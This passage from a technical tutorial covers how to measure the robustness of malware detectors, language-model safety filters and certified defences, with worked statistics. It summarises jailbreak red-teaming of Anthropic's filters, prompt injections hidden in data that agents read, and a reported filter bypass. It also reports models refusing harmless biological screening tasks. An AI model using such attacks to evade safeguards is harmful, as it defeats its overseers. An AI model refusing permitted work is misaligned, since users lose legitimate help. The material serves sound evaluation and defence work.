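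The undefended model's 13% evasion rate under MalGuise should be interpreted more cautiously. Li and colleagues suggest that the image network is insensitive to small local changes in a file. They confirmed that their copy of the attack worked by testing it on the raw-byte detector MalConv, which it evaded more than 90% of the time. However, an attack designed for image-based detectors might do better against AdvDA and its defended versions.

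#### The effect of the threshold

The evasion rate of DART (clean), trained and attacked at 2/255, fell from 40% at an FPR of 0.5% to 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. Evasion should fall as a detector raises more alarms, but the common set also grew between these settings, so the three rates were measured on different sets of files.

The evaluator could separate the two effects by testing each model at every setting on the files it flags at 0.5%. These form the smallest set, and the model also flags all of them at the looser settings. The evaluator could also reuse the files modified by PGD, since that attack ignores the threshold. MalGuise stops as soon as the score falls below the threshold, so the evaluator would have to rerun it for each setting.

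The stated false-positive rates (FPRs) may be too low. The harmless files have no dates, so the study assumes that harmless software doesn't change over time. If new harmless software looks unusual to the detector, the real FPR will be higher than the stated one.

Li and colleagues propose combining a PGD-trained detector with a MalGuise-trained one and raising an alarm if either one flags the input. An attacker would have to evade both, but the pair would also raise more false alarms. Two detectors with FPRs of 1% and independent errors have a combined FPR of 1.99%. A fair comparison would compare the pair with single detectors at an FPR of 1.99%, or tighten both thresholds until the pair's combined FPR was 1%.

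### Models that may decline to answer

Some classifiers may decline to answer, for example by passing a doubtful input to a person. An evaluator then has three outcomes to count. Take a model tested on 1,000 clean inputs, followed by an attack on the 900 that it got right:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean inputs | 900 | 40 | 60 |
| The 900 correct ones, after the attack | 400 | 200 | 300 |

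Clean accuracy is 90%, because a declined input did not get a correct answer. The evasion rate could be any of three numbers:

| Treatment of declined inputs | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as stopped attacks | 200/900 = 22.2% |
| Leave them out | 200/600 = 33.3% |
| Count them as evasions | 500/900 = 55.6% |

If an analyst examines every declined file, the attacker has failed and 22.2% is the right figure. If a self-driving car's sign reader declines to classify an altered stop sign, the attacker may have achieved what they wanted, and 55.6% is more accurate. Excluding declined inputs is hard to justify in either case, because the inputs that count towards a model's score then depend on which ones it declines.

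If declined inputs count as stopped attacks, a model can lower its evasion rate by declining more often, and one that always declines has an evasion rate of zero. Evaluators should therefore compare models that decline the same share of clean inputs, just as they would compare detectors at the same false-positive rate. The baseline should also be allowed to decline. In this example, the evaluator could let it decline the 6% of clean inputs on which it is least confident and use the same confidence threshold under attack.

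*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how far the choice of counting rule can move a result. Its researchers asked language models to screen biological sequences for hazards, and some models refused to engage with the task:

| Model | Refused on toxins | Refused on harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

The researchers scored the models both with refusals excluded and with each refusal counted as an alarm. The true-positive rate (TPR) differed by an order of magnitude between the two methods. For example, if Opus 4.8 had flagged a tenth of the toxins it agreed to screen, its TPR would have been 10% with refusals excluded and 78.8% with them counted as alarms.

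Neither a score that excludes refusals nor one that counts them as alarms fully describes the model. Refusals were much more common on toxins, so excluding them discards useful information. But a refusal doesn't show that the model examined the sequence, since the topic alone may have caused it. Counting refusals as alarms also gives Sonnet 5 a false-positive rate of at least 37.6%, which is too high for routine screening.

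A system can also hand a declined request to another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had filters that sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A score that includes the passed-on prompts measures the two models together, while a score that excludes them covers only prompts that the filters allowed, which may not be typical of the test. Publishing both scores with the share of prompts affected would let readers see how much the filters affect the results.

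### Safety filters on language models

For a safety filter, an evasion is a harmful request that gets a harmful answer, and refusing harmless requests lowers clean accuracy. If a developer reports only how many attacks a filter stops, readers cannot tell whether it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses many of both.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters that check requests to Anthropic's Claude models and the models' answers. They trained the filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. For the first version, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions about weapons. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. However, this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's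 chatbot site, so the result is weak evidence of how well a filter that a company could use would resist attacks.

An improved version, trained with the same rules, refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through even fewer of a sample of the volunteers' attacks, so it looks better on both measures. But the volunteers had aimed those attacks at the first version, so the results may not be fully representative, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

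They then built another set of filters, for chemical weapons only, and chose the thresholds much as a malware researcher would. They tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one with the highest TPR on jailbreaks, subject to these limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 points more than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
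- at most 5% on single requests from WildChat
- at most 5 points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals

In automated tests, these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, so the average over all traffic understates the increase for chemistry students.

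#### Comparing one generation with the next

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
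| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the request, had fewer vulnerabilities per query than the previous generation and refused less traffic, so more refusals can't explain the improvement. The production version also had fewer vulnerabilities per query than the two-stage cascade, but it refused about 40% more traffic, so some of its advantage may come from a stricter operating point. Some may also be due to chance, because the comparison is between one vulnerability and five.

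Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic one refused nearly twice as much as the other. Matching false-positive rates on one dataset doesn't guarantee that they match on another. Similarly, a low-compute filter that uses the main model's internal activity flagged more harmless scientific requests than the filters built from separate language models, even at the same refusal rate on WildChat.

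The production version refuses 0.05% of queries, about 32% less than the 0.073% for the previous-generation system in the table, which is the better reference. The paper also compares the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, an apparent reduction of 87%, but the 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model in a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. If a conversation had eight queries and each had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations would contain a refusal.

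Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can mean that most refusals are wrong. In ten million queries, it amounts to 5,000 refusals. If 200 of the ten million were harmful and the filter caught them all, the other 4,800 refusals, or 96%, would be mistakes. When harmful queries are this rare, developers can use the refusal rate on live traffic as a rough false-positive rate, because nearly all refusals are false positives.

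#### Announcements with half of the evidence

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that its filters were deliberately cautious and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. SC Media reported an internal test of cyberattack tasks in which automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Part of this difference may come from the filters' threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's filters block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that this margin was much larger than at any earlier launch.

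The same announcement describes a new filter that blocks one reported bypass in over 99% of cases. It says the filter also flags more harmless coding requests, but not how many more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic verified that the filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful content, but gave no detection rate. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better filter and how much from a looser one.

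Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The statement ranks the three models but does not give the size of the differences.

#### Independent tests

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Versions of LlamaGuard, a family of filters from Meta, passed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. Each filter ran with its default settings, so the comparison doesn't hold false-positive rates equal. A LlamaGuard filter might catch many more harmful prompts with a lower threshold.

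Young ranks the filters by accuracy, which depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Blocking every prompt would score 64.7% on this test, well above the 38.0% of the lowest-ranked filter. A filter that passed 99% of harmless prompts and caught 4.5% of harmful ones would score about 38%. The same filter would score 98.9% on traffic with one harmful request in a thousand.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also affects Young's main finding. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, scored 91.0% on prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on 145 new ones. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. If a filter caught half of all harmful prompts and passed 99% of harmless ones in both sets, its accuracy would still drop from 69% on the public prompts to 53% on the new ones.

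Qwen3Guard's drop is too large for this to be the whole explanation. It caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts, even assuming that all its errors there were missed harmful prompts, but at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suspects that some filters were trained on the public prompts.

Another difficulty is that the language model behind a filter can refuse harmful requests by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately. A blocked request never reaches the model, so no refusal counts twice. Under encoded attacks, the WildGuard filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests and the model refused another 33 to 45, so the filter produced less than half of the refusals that a reader might credit to it. When the researchers gave the filter the plain request behind each attack, which no real filter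 could access, it blocked 98 of every 100.

In another test, one system refused all 100 harmful requests and a second refused 91. The filter made 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's. The second system might still be safe, but a developer who moved its filter to a model with weaker training would lose nearly all of the protection. An evaluator who also runs the model without the filter can see how many harmful requests the model would have refused anyway, and therefore what the filter adds.

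Zhang and colleagues also measured how often two filters blocked plain requests of different kinds. The figures for harmless requests follow from the differences they report:

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless but harmful-looking requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81% | 10% | 1% |

WildGuard is the better filter if only the harmful requests are considered, but it wrongly blocks about one in eight ordinary requests, which few chatbot companies would accept. Llama Guard caught 81% of the harmful requests here, while no LlamaGuard filter caught more than 21.8% in Young's test, which included this same model. The harmful requests here were plain ones, while many of Young's were jailbreaks, so a filter's TPR depends as much on the set of harmful requests as on the filter itself.

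## How many test items a comparison needs

Robustness tests often use only a few hundred items because attacks take a lot of computation. Measuring clean accuracy means running the model once per image, but an attack of 100 steps that averages each gradient over 20 random draws needs 2,000 gradient computations per image. Some defences are also slow to run. The diffusion purifier DiffPure, for example, takes 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor, about 190 times as long as the classifier alone. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports running one attack on a defence of this kind for two days on two high-end processors.

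Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, needed about 26 seconds to certify their model's answer on one CIFAR-10 image. At that rate, the 200 images they used for most of their CIFAR-10 results take about an hour and a half, and the full test set of 10,000 would take three days.

Sometimes test items are scarce, as with the malware common sets of as few as 54 files. In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) used GPT-4o to detect passport photos that blend two people's faces so that either person could use the passport. They could only test on people who had agreed to let an outside company process their photos, which left 40 people.

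### The uncertainty in one rate

Suppose an attack would evade a model on a share $p$ of all the inputs an evaluator cares about, and the evaluator tests a random sample of $n$. The measured rate $\hat p$ varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 10 evasions in 100 items, the estimated standard error is 3 percentage points. A common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, in this case from 4.1% to 15.9%. Across many large samples, about 95% of such intervals will contain the true rate.

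This simple interval is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, because it calculates the standard error from the measured rate, which may itself be far off. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured one. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

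| Evasions | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 10 of 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 20 of 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 8.3% to 12.0% |

Ten times as many items make the interval only about three times narrower, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$.

An evaluator comparing two models should calculate an interval for the difference between their evasion rates instead of checking whether the two rates' intervals overlap. The Wilson intervals for 10 and 20 evasions overlap, for example, but the interval for the difference can still exclude zero. If the rates come from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ points, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points, which just excludes zero.

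A small sample is enough to detect a large effect. In the test of ten safety filters, Young gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for all 1,445 prompts and 8.2 points for the 145 new ones. One filter's accuracy was 57 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, far more than sampling error would produce.

### When no attack succeeds

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the model can't be evaded. But a model with a true evasion rate of 2% would also survive 100 independent attacks 13% of the time. The chance of seeing no evasions in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

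$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if none of 100 items evades the classifier, the 95% upper limit on the evasion rate is about 3%. The Wilson limit in the table is a little higher, mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. To support a claim that the evasion rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 items with no evasions, or about 4,700 if one attack succeeds.

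In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) compared two versions of an AI system that writes medical reports, attacking each with instructions hidden in the data it reads. Attacks that tried to make the system misuse its tools succeeded in 7 of 25 trials on the original version and in none of 25 on the redesigned one. This is good evidence of an improvement, but the Wilson interval for the attack success rate on the redesigned version still extends to 13.3%.

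False-positive rates have the same problem. GPT-4o flagged none of the 40 genuine passport photos in Ramachandra and Li's test, but a classifier with a false-positive rate of 7% would also flag none about one time in twenty. At a border crossing with 10,000 honest travellers a day, that rate would mean 700 false alarms a day. Ramachandra and Li therefore warn that their result doesn't rule out false alarms in real use.

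### Testing both models on the same items

Suppose an evaluator attacks a baseline and a defended model on the same 200 items from their common set, using an attack suited to each model:

| | Defended model withstands the attack | Attack evades the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline withstands the attack** | 152 | 6 |
| **Attack evades the baseline** | 18 | 24 |

The evasion rate is 21% for the baseline (42 of 200) and 15% for the defended model (30 of 200). An ordinary test for two separate samples gives a p-value of 0.12, meaning that if the models were equally robust, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. This is above the usual threshold of 5%, so the evaluator couldn't claim an improvement.

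That test ignores the fact that both models faced the same items. On 176 of them, the two models had the same outcome, so these items don't favour either model. Only the other 24 do, and 18 of those favour the defended model. If the models were equally robust, each of the 24 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6:

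$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{24}{i}\frac{1}{2^{24}} = \frac{2 \times 190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.023.$$

The same totals now give fairly good evidence of an improvement. If $u$ items evade only the baseline and $v$ evade only the defended model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u + v - \frac{(u-v)^2}{n}},$$

or 2.4 points in this example, compared with 3.8 for separate samples. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 1.3 to 10.7 points. It is worth reporting beside the p-value because it shows that the defence might help a great deal or hardly at all.

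Readers can't run McNemar's test from the two evasion rates alone. With the same totals of 42 and 30, the models' results could differ on as few as 12 items or as many as 72. The p-value would be 0.0005 in the first case and about 0.2 in the second. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each item, or at least the four counts in the table.

Kearns does report the counts. When the instructions were hidden in records that the system retrieves, they succeeded in 31 of 100 trials against the original version and 10 of 100 against the redesign. The two versions differed in 23 trials, 22 of which favoured the redesign, so the p-value is below 0.0001.

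### Finding the required number

A test with too few items will often miss a real difference. Its power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%. To count as detected at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of samples, the true difference $\delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

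$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}.$$

When the two models face separate samples of $n$ items and both have rates near $p$, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

Near 50%, detecting a difference of 2 points takes $7.85 \times 0.5 / 0.02^2$, or about 9,800 items per model. If both models face the same items and disagree on a share $D$ of them, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{D/n}$ and the requirement becomes

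$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,D}{\delta^2}.$$

With disagreement on 10% of items, about 2,000 are enough.

| Difference to detect | Separate items, per model | Same items, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 310 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 7,850 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 31,400 |

Testing both models on the same items reduces the number needed more when the models are similar. If they disagreed on 30% of items, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 5,900 items. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on half of the items, and using the same ones for both would not reduce the number needed.

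CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to establish many published leads. The 0.46-point lead reported for a fast training method in November 2026 would take about 37,000 images to detect reliably if the two networks disagreed on 10% of them. The top two networks on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard are 0.12 points apart, a difference of six images out of 5,000. That difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if the networks disagreed on those six images and no others.

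Comparing two success rates takes fewer items when both are near 0% or 100%, because measured rates vary less there. *GuidedBench* (2025), which compares jailbreak methods on 200 harmful requests, reports 95% intervals that are 6.2 points wide on average. It concludes that 200 requests give more than 90% power, since the gaps between methods typically exceed 10 points. Separate samples of 200 do give about 90% power to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 15%, but only about 52% power to distinguish 45% from 55%. Testing both methods on the same requests would increase the power by an amount that depends on how often their results differ.

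Testing many candidate defences on every item can take too much computation. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated many versions of a protective program for AI agents and first tested each on a small mixture of tasks. They dropped a version early only if it was clearly worse than having no defence, and ran the rest on the full set. This saves computation without inflating the scores of weak versions. Stopping a test as soon as a favoured defence looks better would bias the comparison, because the evaluator would have several chances to stop on a lucky result.

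### When the items are not independent

The formulas assume $n$ independent items, but the effective number is often smaller. For example, if a model has 60% clean accuracy on 500 items, the denominator of its evasion rate includes only the 300 it classified correctly.

Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with AI agents in *ASPI*. They gave each agent an incomplete task, waited for it to ask the user for the missing detail, and hid an attack in the reply. The attack never reached an agent that didn't ask, so they excluded those cases. Several agents asked in only 55% to 73% of the 728 scenarios, which left roughly 400 to 530 for each. The remaining scenarios also differed between agents, so Sehwag and colleagues repeated the analysis on those in which all ten agents had asked. The agents were still more vulnerable when the attack came in a reply, and their ranking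 stayed the same.

#### Related items

Kearns's 100 trials per type of attack consisted of 20 scenarios, each run on five language models. A cleverly written scenario may fool several models, so the five results are related. Malware files from one family and rewordings of one harmful request are related in the same way. If items come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

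$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With five models per scenario and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in the same scenario, 100 trials give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a 10% success rate would widen from 5.5–17.4% to about 3.6–24.6%.

Kearns checked the effect by treating each scenario as a single item and comparing how many of the five models it fooled before and after the redesign:

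| Where the attack was hidden | Fooled fewer models | Fooled more | No change | p-value by scenario | p-value by trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records | 13 | 1 | 6 | 0.002 | below 0.0001 |
| Text fields | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.039 | 0.0009 |

Both improvements remain significant, but the evidence for the second is much weaker than the trial-by-trial test suggests.

Ramachandra and Li had three altered photos of each person, so they measured the uncertainty by resampling people instead of photos, a form of bootstrap:

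1. Draw 40 people at random from the 40 in the test, allowing the same person more than once.
2. Collect all the altered photos of the people drawn and calculate the difference between the two detectors' miss rates.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

They used this method to compare two sets of instructions for GPT-4o. The model missed 70.0% of the altered photos with handwritten instructions and 19.2% with instructions chosen from 50 computer-generated candidates. The difference was 50.8 percentage points, with an interval of 43.3 to 58.3.

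Even a careful interval like this one applies only to the mixture of attacks tested. With the chosen instructions, GPT-4o missed 23 of the 40 photos made with one blending method and none of the 80 made with two others. On photos made only with the first method, the miss rate would be closer to 58% than to the overall 19%.

#### Repeated runs

Running the same item many times doesn't replace testing more items. Suppose an attack always works on half of all items and never on the rest. If an evaluator runs it 20 times on each of 50 items, the 950 repeats add no information. The correct standard error is 7.1 points, based on 50 items, but the binomial formula gives 1.6 points if all 1,000 results are treated as independent.

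Repeating a test item is useful when the model or the attack is random, because it shows how reliably the attack works on that item. Repeats can't correct a flaw that the items share. For example, the protective programs in *EvoSafeHarness* could learn to block a file name that appears in the test attacks, and would then fail as soon as an attacker renamed the file. More runs wouldn't reveal this, because every run contains the same name. The researchers had a separate AI reviewer look for such rules without seeing the test tasks.

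### Subsets, winners and training runs

An evaluator who can't run the full test set should choose a subset at random, before seeing any results. Lyu and colleagues measured how much using a subset can change the results. They tested three versions of a defence, each at four noise levels. The defence classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The accuracies below are for a budget of zero.

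| Test images | Accuracy compared with all 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 to 2.0 points lower |
| 200 | 1.8 to 6.6 points lower |

Most of these differences are no larger than chance would produce. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for 500 random images and 2.8 for 200. All twelve results are lower on the subsets, but they aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence, because the models were tested on the same images. If a subset contains a few too many hard images, every model's accuracy falls.

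Sharing the images removes part of this error from a comparison, but not all of it. The next table shows the lead of Lyu and colleagues' adaptive method over a well-tuned standard version, in percentage points:

| Noise level | 200 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| 0.25 | +2.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| 1.0 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.5 |

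At the lowest noise level, the adaptive method loses on 200 images and wins on 10,000. Readers can't always tell how many images a study used. Lyu and colleagues found that the code released with an earlier study certifies 500 images, although the paper says it used the full test set.

Kearns's 20 scenarios per type of attack and Young's 145 new prompts were written for those studies, so they aren't random samples of what real attackers would try. The intervals show how much the results might vary with similar items, but they don't cover the very different items that attackers may write.

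#### Many comparisons

Comparing many models makes a false difference likely. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, 45 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference about 90% of the time. The real tests overlap, so the exact figure differs, but the risk is still high. Young used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a p-value had to be below $0.05/45$, or 0.0011. Kearns's scenario-level p-value for text fields, 0.039, is above even the threshold for two tests, 0.025.

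Picking the best of many candidates also makes it look better than it is. If 20 defences all have a true evasion rate of 20% and an evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 100 items, the best will show a rate of about 13% on average. Testing the winner again on new items corrects this. Ramachandra and Li chose among their 50 candidate instructions using photos of ten people, then tested the winner on photos of the 40 other people. The first set had only 30 altered photos, so one extra miss changed the miss rate by 3.3 points, and the winner may not have been the best candidate. Its score on the new people is still a fair estimate of its performance.

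#### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far apply to particular trained networks. Comparing training methods also requires accounting for the randomness of training. Lyu and colleagues trained each version three times. For the standard version with its original settings, accuracy at one noise level on all 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs, compared with a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of images.

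If both methods vary this much and a developer trains one network with each, the standard error of the difference is at least 3.7 points, no matter how many images the test uses. Training three networks with each method would lower that minimum to 2.1 points. With better settings, the standard deviation at the same noise level fell to 0.2 points, so the number of training runs a comparison needs varies greatly.

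### More items do not make an attack stronger

Sampling error is only one part of the error in a measured robust accuracy. If $R$ is the true robust accuracy, $R_A$ the accuracy that attack $A$ would leave on all inputs and $\hat R_A$ the accuracy measured on a sample, then

$$\hat R_A - R = (\hat R_A - R_A) + (R_A - R).$$

The first term is sampling error, which can be positive or negative and shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the share of all inputs that evade the classifier but that the attack missed. It is never negative, and testing more items doesn't reduce it.

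In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested DiffPure on 512 random CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8 and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%, with a margin of 0.39 points. That margin is too small to include the error from sampling 512 images. The standard error from sampling is 2.0 points, and the Wilson interval is 66.6% to 74.4%. The best earlier defence with the same architecture and no extra data had a robust accuracy of 65.2% on the same images.

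To check that their sample was representative, Nie and colleagues compared other defended models' accuracies on it with RobustBench's figures for larger test sets. They concluded that most differences were below 1.5 points and that the models' relative performance stayed the same. In their tables, 16 of 25 differences are below 1.5 points, which supports the first claim, and the largest is 3.0. The second claim is slightly too strong, because two networks with robust accuracies of 66.44% and 66.09% on the full set switched order on the sample, with 66.41% and 67.77%. Still, differences of this size are normal for 512 random images, and the sample was good enough to estimate DiffPure's accuracy under that attack to within a few points.

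The attack caused the larger error. A white-box attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through dozens of cleaning steps, and storing all of those steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation and uses a constant amount of memory. They averaged over 20 random draws and ran two versions of AutoAttack. They also ran the gradient-free Square Attack separately, which left accuracy at 85.4%. They took its failure to beat the gradient attack as evidence against gradient masking, although randomness can disrupt both kinds of attack.

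*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the original attack on DiffPure because its adjoint method depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a stronger attack and reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. DiffPure had seemed about five points better than the best comparable defence, but this result put it about 18 points behind. *ADBM* (2024) called the original attack flawed and found later evaluations of DiffPure insufficient too, so even 46.88% may be too high.

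Testing all 10,000 images with the original attack would have made the result look more reliable, by narrowing the interval to about 0.9 points either side of roughly 70%, but the estimate would still have been at least 24 points too high. Testing 50 random images with the stronger attack would have given an interval of roughly 34% to 60%, which is wide but excludes the original figure. The re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" needed only 100 images per dataset to show that most of the defense's apparent robustness was false.

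An evaluator with limited computing time should first strengthen the attack on a small random sample until accuracy stops falling. They can then use the remaining time to run that attack on as many new items as the comparison requires, which may be thousands if two defended models differ by a few percentage points.

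## Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Attacks bound robust accuracy from above, while proofs bound it from below. If a proof establishes that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on an input, no future attack within that budget can succeed there. Certified accuracy, $R_{\text{cert}}$, is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with such a proof. For any valid attack $A$,

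$$R_{\text{cert}}(\epsilon) \le R(\epsilon) \le R_A(\epsilon).$$

Suppose an evaluator can certify the correct answer on 550 of 1,000 images. On another 300, the model misclassifies the original image or an attack evades it. The remaining 150 are undecided, so robust accuracy on this test set is between 55% and 70%. Better attacks and better proofs can both narrow that range.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every similar image. Certified accuracy therefore excludes stable wrong answers.

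### Verifying the network itself

Verification works directly on the network's equations. An exact, or complete, verifier finds an evading input whenever one exists. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If 50 units can switch between these two cases within the budget, the verifier may have to consider up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a quadrillion. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

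Relaxed, or incomplete, verifiers save time by calculating a range that contains every possible output but may be too wide. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer. For example, suppose an attacker can change an input $x = 1$ by up to 0.3. One unit computes $3x$, another computes $2x$, and the correct class leads by the difference between them. The units range from 2.1 to 3.9 and from 1.4 to 2.6, so the method calculates a minimum lead of $2.1 - 2.6 = -0.5$ and can't certify the answer. But both units depend on the same $x$, so the lead always equals $x$ and never falls below 0.7, which means the model is robust on this input even though the verifier can't certify it.

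A low certified accuracy can therefore mean a weak model or a loose proof. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), adversarially trained networks are especially hard to verify. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which makes networks easier to verify but often lowers clean accuracy. Training with the crude ranges above works better than training with tighter ones, apparently because tighter ranges make optimisation harder. The best recent methods combine the crude ranges with adversarial training.

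Another option is to limit in advance how fast the network's scores can change. If a change of size $s$ in the input can change the vector of scores by at most $Ls$, both measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. An answer that leads its closest rival by $M$ is then safe within a radius of

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.6, the radius is 0.42, and calculating it takes a single run of the network. For ordinary networks, this formula gives a radius close to zero. If a network has 20 layers, each with a constant of 2, multiplying the constants gives a bound on $L$ of about a million, and the same lead gives a radius of 0.0000004. Developers therefore build networks whose layers all have a constant of 1.

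### Randomized smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing puts a new classifier around an existing one. The smoothed classifier's answer is whichever class the original network would return most often if random noise were added to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made this the standard method for $\ell_2$ budgets. To certify an image, they proceed as follows:

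1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Do this 100 times and note which class the network returns most often.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network assigns to that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the true probability of that class, using a one-sided binomial interval with 99.9% confidence.
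4. If $\underline{p}$ is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return the class with a certified radius of $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$.

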